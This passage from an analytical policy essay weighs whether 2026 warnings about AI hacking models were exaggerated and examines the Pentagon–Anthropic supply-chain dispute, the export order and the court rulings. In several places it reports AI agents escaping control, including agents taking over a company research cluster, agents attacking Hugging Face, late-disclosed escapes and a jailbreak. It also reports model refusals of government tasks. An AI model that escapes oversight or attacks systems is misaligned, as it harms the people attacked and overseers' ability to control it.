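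The Montreal AI Ethics Institute goes further and argues that this kind of talk helps companies avoid regulation. That is hard to reconcile with the events of 2026, when alarm over Mythos led to Order 14409 and an export order then took two of Anthropic's models off the market. According to Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026), the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI depend on worldwide adoption of their best models, which such restrictions could prevent. Warnings can therefore attract investors but also lead to restrictions that seriously hurt a company's business.

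A motive to exaggerate should change how much weight officials give to a warning, but it isn't evidence that the warning is false. Probability theory makes this precise:

odds after the warning = odds before × (chance of a warning if the capability is real ÷ chance of a warning if it isn't)

As a made-up example, suppose an official thinks there is a one in five chance (odds of 1 to 4) that a model has some dangerous capability. The company would certainly announce the capability if it were real, and would announce it half the time if it weren't. The announcement should then double the official's odds to 2 to 4, or a one in three chance. If the company would make the announcement either way, the estimate should stay at one in five. It should fall only if the company were more likely to announce a capability its model lacked than one it had.

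The same skepticism applies to people who play down the danger. AISLE sells a service that competes with Mythos. Jensen Huang, who has called the risks overblown, runs Nvidia, which sells chips for AI. Officials therefore need evidence from people who don't gain from the answer, or tests that others can repeat.

### How the doubts have held up

By June there was enough public evidence to check some of the claims. The critics who called Mythos Preview an ordinary step forward were wrong about its ability to turn known flaws into attacks. Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking benchmarks, most of which test this skill, and found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. The two models had looked equally capable partly because some testers had used an early version of Mythos, and partly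 because both models scored close to the maximum on several tests.

Skeptics had a stronger case about Mythos's ability to find flaws. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than the earlier tools.

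In April, the number of serious flaws on public record across 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level, and in May it was 262% above. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use to the organisations searching their code. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on using them.

The curl maintainers and the internet company Cloudflare both said that Mythos raised few false alarms, which partly answers Schneier and Lie's question. Epoch AI thinks this is partly because Mythos can test whether a suspected flaw is real by trying to write an attack for it. Such testing would save experts a lot of time, even if Mythos didn't find more flaws than earlier models.

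Some early evidence that the warnings about Mythos were exaggerated turned out to be weak. In the spring, Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reported that the firm VulnCheck could tie only one publicly catalogued flaw directly to Project Glasswing. At the time, Anthropic was keeping almost all of its findings secret until someone had fixed the flaws, so the public count would have been low whether or not the findings were real.

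AISI's tests of OpenAI's models confirmed Schneier and Lie's prediction that Mythos wouldn't be unique. EFF uses the same point to argue that restricting Anthropic alone made little sense, which is a strong criticism of the June order.

Marcus also wrote in June that "the world has not ended". That is weak evidence about Mythos itself, because Anthropic had kept it from the public. The release of GPT-5.5 without a catastrophe is better evidence that this level of hacking ability doesn't lead directly to disaster.

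Britain's NCSC noticed a rise in real attacks only in the autumn. That slow rise partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, though the delay was months rather than the decades that electricity took. *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems* (Greig and Smalley, 2026) reports a November letter in which Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds cited AI-powered intrusions in Japan and warned that attackers could exploit flaws faster than many organisations could repair them.

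Some warnings went well beyond the evidence. In September, Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. He worried that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face "could be capable of taking over the entire internet", causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or more. Ciaran Martin, who used to run the NCSC, replied that this was "not a credible warning", because Amodei hadn't explained how the attack would work, how the agents would stay in place or how they would escape the police. The forecast runs until September 2027, so it could still come true, but nobody can check the reasoning behind it.

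*The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) collects similar doubts from security professionals. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety, claimed that people couldn't unplug a frontier model because it would copy itself to thousands of other computers. Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, answered that there was "a zero chance" of Anthropic's best models doing this, because they run only on highly specialised machines in data centres.

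Tait is convincing about home and office computers. He is less convincing about other data centres, since OpenAI's agents gained full control of one of the company's own research clusters. An agent also doesn't need to copy itself to do damage. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so while their models were still running on OpenAI's machines.

The experts Johnson spoke to wanted governments to act. Matt Hartman, a former official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, said companies could monitor their agents, limit their permissions and look for unusual behaviour, though this would reduce speed and capability somewhat. In September, Khlaaf called for claims of danger that people can "prove or disprove", as quoted by the AI Now Institute. Companies have made that difficult. They often disclosed their agents' escapes weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers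 had discovered them, according to *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune.

### Is a review worth the delay?

An official who still isn't sure whether a company is exaggerating can compare the cost of checking with the loss that checking might prevent. Let *p* be the chance that the claimed capability is real, *r* the share of the resulting loss that a review would prevent, *L* that loss if nobody reviews the model, and *C* the cost of delaying it. A review is worthwhile if:

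p × r × L > C

The figures here are invented to show how the calculation works. Suppose a review would prevent 30% of a $20 billion loss and the delay would cost $200 million. If the capability is real, the review saves $6 billion on average. The review is therefore worth the delay if the chance that the capability is real is more than $200 million divided by $6 billion, or about 3.3%. Someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that the company is exaggerating should still support the review, because the remaining 10% is about three times that threshold.

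The answer can change a great deal with the other numbers:

| Invented case | Break-even chance that the capability is real |
|---|---|
| Original figures | 3.3% |
| Delay costs $600 million | 10% |
| Review prevents only 5% of the loss | 20% |
| Loss is $2 billion | 33% |
| Government withdraws the model, at a cost of $5 billion | 83% |

The critics dispute different parts of this formula. Khlaaf and Marcus mostly question *p*. AISLE's experiment bears on *r*, because reviewing one model prevents little if an attacker can use another. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a smaller *L*, at least if defenders prepare. The security professionals who objected to the June order worried about *C*, because the order took a useful tool away from defenders. The last row shows how someone can believe a warning, support a review and still oppose a withdrawal. That row's figure assumes that a withdrawal prevents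 no more of the loss than a review does. If it prevented more, the break-even figure would be lower.

As with expected harm, a belief about machine intelligence matters here only if it changes the numbers enough to change a decision. Suppose it leads one official to put *p* at 10% and another to put it at 90%. With the original figures, both should support the review, but they should disagree about the withdrawal, because its 83% threshold lies between their estimates.

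One weakness of the formula is that it favors people who make dramatic claims. If *L* is $200 billion, which is within the range Amodei suggested, the break-even chance falls to about 0.33%, and almost any warning would justify a review. That is a reason to ask, as Ciaran Martin did, for an account of how the loss would happen before putting such a large number into the calculation. Officials also have to pay for every review, including reviews of harmless models. They can reduce that cost by using a quick screening test to select only the more suspicious models for a full review.

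### The president's "hoax"

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei's essay, President Trump published six posts about AI on Truth Social. He wrote that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" was "a HOAX" (*Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, Associated Press, published by ABC News, 2026). He added that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The same day, he phoned Huang, who was on stage at a technology conference, and told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over" (Basu, *I am the Hoax Buster*, 2026).

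Trump was responding to Amodei's call for restraint, which Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had supported. Share prices had also fallen. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026), an AFP report, adds that data centres had become a major issue in the coming midterm elections and that China's president was due at the White House the following week. Trump argued that limits on AI would help China. He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. He meant this as a criticism, but it is also one of the better arguments against the idea that the warnings were only marketing.

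His main target was the fear that AI would take over or wipe people out. "All other things bad" could also cover hacking, but he credited his administration with stopping Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, so he probably thought the company's models could do some harm.

Trump's administration had already set up a review of models' hacking abilities and taken two models offline. Within three weeks of the posts, he had also signed the accord with AI companies and announced the Super Intelligence Force. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) notes that CISA had no visible part in the new task force. In October, federal agencies issued voluntary practices for handling "rogue" AI agents (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*). On 12 November, the task force discussed how to get banks,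 energy companies and other critical businesses to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences.

One explanation is that senior officials disagreed. Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026), which summarises an article in The Atlantic, describes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chief of Staff Susie Wiles as open to regulation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly wanted the federal government not to interfere. David Sacks had blamed the alarm on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". This account is second-hand and doesn't fully fit the record, because Lutnick himself signed the order against Anthropic's models in June.

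Lutnick's case shows that an official's general opinion of regulation can be a poor guide to what he does about a particular model. Inferring a government's beliefs or motives from its actions is also unreliable. An administration might restrict a model because it believes the warnings, because it wants to be careful in case they are true, or because it has a quarrel with the company.

Trump's words probably affected the form of the later measures. He opposed binding rules in September, and the accord and the guidance on rogue agents that followed were both voluntary. But by early December he had not revoked Order 14409 or dropped the August framework for testing hacking abilities, which suggests that the government still treated models as dangerous.

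## Do governments use the danger label for other purposes?

An official who calls a product a threat to national security can often do things he otherwise couldn't. A security claim let Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick skip the usual public consultation in June 2026. Someone who wants to punish a company or hold back a foreign rival therefore has a reason to cite security, whether or not the product is dangerous.

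### How an issue becomes a security threat

In the late 1990s the international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out a theory of this process, which they call securitisation, in their book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. It begins when someone with authority, usually a state official, declares that something threatens the survival of a thing people value, such as the state or its economy. The attempt succeeds only if an audience accepts the claim, and the official can then take measures that people would not normally tolerate.

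The June export order mostly follows these steps. Lutnick was the speaker, the threat was that foreigners would misuse two Anthropic models, and the exceptional measure was a licence requirement that took both models offline worldwide. The audience is harder to identify. Anthropic obeyed under threat of criminal penalties, so this doesn't show that it was persuaded. Members of Congress and a customer were challenging the order within two weeks.

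Later scholars, often grouped as the Paris School, think officials also turn issues into security matters through routine paperwork, surveillance and inspection, without any dramatic speech. That describes the testing under Order 14409 better than a theory centered on speeches does. It also helps explain how President Trump could call fears of AI a hoax in September while his agencies kept a system for testing models' hacking abilities.

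Buzan and his colleagues study how a claim of danger succeeds, and leave open whether the danger is real. A governor who orders people to evacuate before a hurricane goes through the same steps as one who invents a threat to win an election. So saying that governments have securitised AI is not, by itself, a criticism of AI policy. The theory is useful for examining who made the claim and what it allowed them to do, but finding out whether a model can break into a network still requires testing the model.

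### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

One federal judge has found that American officials used a security label for another purpose. The case concerns Anthropic's contracts with the Pentagon and began months before the June order.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that Anthropic got a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and received a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Throughout this time, Anthropic's terms prohibited the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could choose a target and fire without a person deciding.

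In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new Pentagon platform. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that the people who wrote surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth thought that no supplier should have a veto over military operations. His argument is also serious, because commanders need to know that their equipment will work and voters can't remove a company's chief executive.

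On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's contractors. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, the law behind Biden's 2023 reporting duties, to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because Hegseth would be treating Claude as both too risky to use and too important to do without.

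Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" on Truth Social. Agencies such as the Pentagon had six months to phase the technology out. About an hour after Trump's order, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. He signed the formal designation on 3 March.

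### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth relied on two laws that let officials exclude a supplier to protect government computer systems. Congress passed the first in 2010 because it worried that attackers could tamper with technology made around the world before the military bought it. The second, from 2018, covers federal agencies more widely. Challenges under it must go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to sue twice.

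| | 2010 law | 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add functions or otherwise "subvert" a system | Much the same, or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Court | District court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August | Designation lawful, 25 September, by two votes to one |

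On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures before her, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals judges thought a financial loss to one company mattered less than interfering in how the military obtains AI during a war. MeriTalk reported that, under the two rulings together, Anthropic could not have Pentagon contracts but could still work for other agencies, and defence contractors could use Claude for anything except their Pentagon work.

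In August Judge Lin ruled that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. Much of her evidence came from the government's four-page justification, written by Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had been negotiating with Amodei. He wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The day after the designation, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which seems inconsistent with suspecting the company of sabotage.

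The government's technical argument also changed during the case. In mid-March Michael warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during a military operation. But Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it can't access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Government lawyers then argued that the company might tamper with a future version. They conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, whose inner workings people can't readily check. Judge Lin concluded that the government's only remaining argument was that it didn't trust Anthropic because of the company's public statements.

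Judge Lin also found that officials had broken the 2010 law's procedures. Hegseth had to consider milder measures and explain to Congress why they wouldn't work, but the record contained only a standard statement that there were none. But she rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

A month later the appeals court reached the opposite conclusion about the 2018 law. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had ample reason to worry about whether Claude would work when needed. Restrictions that Anthropic trains into the model had stopped it from doing tasks for government users more than once. There had also been a dispute about whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation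 abroad. In his view, officials excluded Anthropic because it refused an essential contract term, not because of its opinions.

Some of these facts look weaker in the California record. One set of refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. Before the designation, Amodei had also told the Pentagon that he did not object to Claude's use in the operation abroad.

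The main legal disagreement in Washington was about motive. Anthropic argued that the 2018 law targets hostile actors. The majority answered that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without bad intentions, so Anthropic's reasons for its conduct don't matter. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deliberate, deceptive subversion. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, warns that ordinary licence terms could now make a company a security risk. Officials must still find that an exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure would be enough, but this requirement protects companies only if judges examine those findings closely.

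Both courts could be right about the wording, since "any person" is broader than "an adversary". Their explanations of why officials acted are harder to reconcile. Katsas's explanation fits Hegseth's ultimatum, which was about contract terms and came before Amodei's statement. A refusal to accept those terms is also a good reason for the Pentagon to stop buying Claude. But that refusal doesn't explain why Hegseth tried to stop a company that makes army boots from using Claude in its accounts department. Judge Lin's explanation fits that attempt better, and the government's lawyers conceded that no statute allowed it.

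The designation under the 2018 law remains in force. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reports that after Judge Lin's ruling, Michael said Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk". By then the Pentagon was finishing its removal of Claude. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that American companies could otherwise face punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government may appeal against Judge Lin's decision.

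### A dispute about terms of use

The same government imposed the supply-chain label and the June export order on Anthropic within four months, but in response to opposite complaints. In February, officials objected that Anthropic put too many limits on what Claude would do for the military, so the label was about the conditions on which the company would sell its model. In June, they objected that Fable 5's limits were too easy to get around, and the export order was about what the model could do in the wrong hands.

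Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that in May government lawyers were defending the designation in court while the administration looked for ways to use Mythos against cyber threats. A government could do both without contradicting itself if it wanted to use powerful models and keep them from its enemies. It would still be a mistake to cite the designation as evidence that officials thought Claude's capabilities were dangerous.

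The judges came closest to making an argument about the technology. At the May hearing, Katsas said the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. These are fair worries about any frontier model in a weapons system, but they apply just as much to the models the Pentagon buys from Anthropic's competitors, so they can't explain why officials singled out Anthropic.

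### Was the June order retaliation?

The quarrel gave people reason to suspect the export order. Rasser recalls that Michael had called Amodei "a liar" with "a god-complex" on social media, and thinks an observer could reasonably see personal animosity as a factor. Lutnick's letter gave Anthropic no specifics about the security concern. The suspicion grew in August, when Judge Lin found that senior officials had already used national security as a pretext for punishing the company.

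But her ruling did not cover the June order, which a different department issued. The order also had two causes outside the quarrel, Amazon's jailbreak report and the National Security Agency's reported earlier push for export controls. If officials had only wanted to hurt Anthropic, they would have had little reason to ask OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks later.

The way the order ended also suggests that revenge wasn't the motive, though less clearly. According to Axios' *Scoop*, Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped to calm the dispute, and an administration source said Anthropic had "worked positively with the government". But Judge Lin thought officials in the Pentagon dispute might well have made a quiet deal after punishing the company in public, so a quick settlement doesn't rule out a punitive motive. The two measures differ more clearly in how they became known. Trump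 and Hegseth announced theirs on social media before anyone had done the paperwork, which fits an attempt to make an example of someone, while Lutnick sent a private letter and Anthropic made the order public.

The evidence therefore doesn't show that the June order was retaliation. Bad feeling quite possibly made officials less patient, which would help explain the short deadline. Axios reported in late June that the Pentagon, which was fighting the company in court, still had to approve Fable's return. A department with a real security concern should perhaps have that power, but outsiders couldn't know whether the Pentagon was using it for that reason.

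### Rivalry with China

Competition with China gives American officials another motive for calling AI models dangerous. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the report's examples. Companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good at the work. The chairs call the trend a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

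These recommendations would help American developers whether or not the Chinese models are dangerous. Even so, CAISI's hijacking tests of DeepSeek's models support them, and a power company would be unwise to depend on software from a country that might one day want to attack it. But a ban based on nationality would exclude a better defended Chinese model, as GLM-5.2 may be, while allowing a poorly defended American one. A security standard for all models would deal with hijacking more directly, but it would not remove the worry about depending on a rival, which has more to do with the supplier than with what the model can do.

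Rivalry can also lead a government to restrict models less, as when Trump's worry about Chinese competition delayed Order 14409. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) argues that once the administration treats American leadership in AI as a security need, it can describe any slowdown as dangerous, which makes security an argument against safety measures.

Rivalry with China is a poor explanation of the June export order. Axios reports that when Fable went offline, companies hurried to replace it with other models, including cheaper Chinese ones. An official whose main aim was to beat China would not have wanted that.

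### Firms that have read the rules

A security label can also help some American companies against others. The White House showed its unpublished August framework for testing models only to selected companies. Stan reports that more than 25 organisations, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, wrote to the White House to ask it to publish the framework. They argue that secrecy strengthens the largest developers while everyone else has to guess what it says.

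The large companies that have read the rules have an advantage over newcomers, though probably a modest one for now. A newcomer might spend weeks finding out whom to call, but most small developers don't make models good enough at hacking to need review, and American open-weight models are reportedly exempt. The review mainly burdens the same large companies. Keeping the rules secret would matter more if a small company built a closed model near the frontier, or if officials began to favour developers they already knew when choosing trusted partners.

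The large companies don't seem to have asked for secrecy. In June both Anthropic and OpenAI were pressing the administration to replace case-by-case decisions with a settled process, and OpenAI said that this kind of government access process should not become "the long-term default". Anthropic wanted a transparent and fair process set out in law. Formal rules could also benefit big companies, because they can afford the lawyers. Similarly, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to get regulation that suited it. But published rules would at least let a small competitor see what it had to do. Nobody has produced evidence that officials kept the framework secret to help the large firms, even if the secrecy has that effect.

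### What mixed motives do and don't show

Officials often have several reasons for one decision, and a danger can be real even when some of those reasons are bad. Hegseth's opinion of Amodei doesn't change the fact that Mythos took over AISI's simulated network. AISI's British testers had no part in the Pentagon's quarrel, and they found similar abilities in OpenAI's models.

Motives matter more when the evidence is secret. If an inspector reports that a restaurant's door is locked, anyone can check, so the inspector's motives don't matter. When officials say they have seen something alarming but can't show it, the public has to rely on their honesty and judgement, and a grudge is a good reason to doubt both. Motives can also affect the remedy, because an official who has found a real problem may choose a harsher measure than it needs in order to hurt the company.

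It is seldom possible to find out directly what an official was thinking, but some features of a measure make a security motive more or less likely. If officials are responding to danger, they should treat similarly capable models alike, whoever makes them. They should publish as much of their reasoning as they safely can. They should also lift a restriction once the developer has fixed the problem. The American measures do unevenly on these tests:

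| Measure | Similar models treated alike? | Reasons published? | Ends when the problem is fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon designation of Anthropic | No, if the concern is the technology | Mostly through lawsuits | No end date |
| June export order | Partly | No | Yes, after 18 days |
| August testing framework | Can't be checked; US open models reportedly exempt | No | Review lasts up to 30 days |
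| House chairs' proposals on Chinese models | No, they depend on origin | Yes | A developer can't fix its nationality |

The evidence that the June order treated Anthropic unequally is mixed. Only Anthropic had to withdraw anything, but officials thought its models were ahead of any rival's, and they also asked OpenAI to limit its next release, GPT-5.6. OpenAI received a request rather than an order, but its model was not yet on sale, and Anthropic had reportedly resisted requests to withdraw Fable. Officials could settle much of the doubt by stating which level of ability leads to which response.

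The government does worst at publishing its reasons. It has not released the evaluation behind the June order. Anthropic learned the basis for the Pentagon's designation only after it sued, and the explanation changed within a week. Some secrecy is justified, because a full description of a jailbreak would help attackers. But officials could have published a short account of how serious the flaw was and which other models they had tested for it.

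The June order does best on the last test, because Lutnick withdrew it once Anthropic had added a filter for the technique Amazon found. But he also obtained largely unrelated promises about future models.

It is much less clear what would end the Pentagon's designation. Hegseth's ultimatum implied that Anthropic could avoid the label by accepting his terms. But his department later told Judge Lin it feared Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract allowed, a risk that signing would not have removed.
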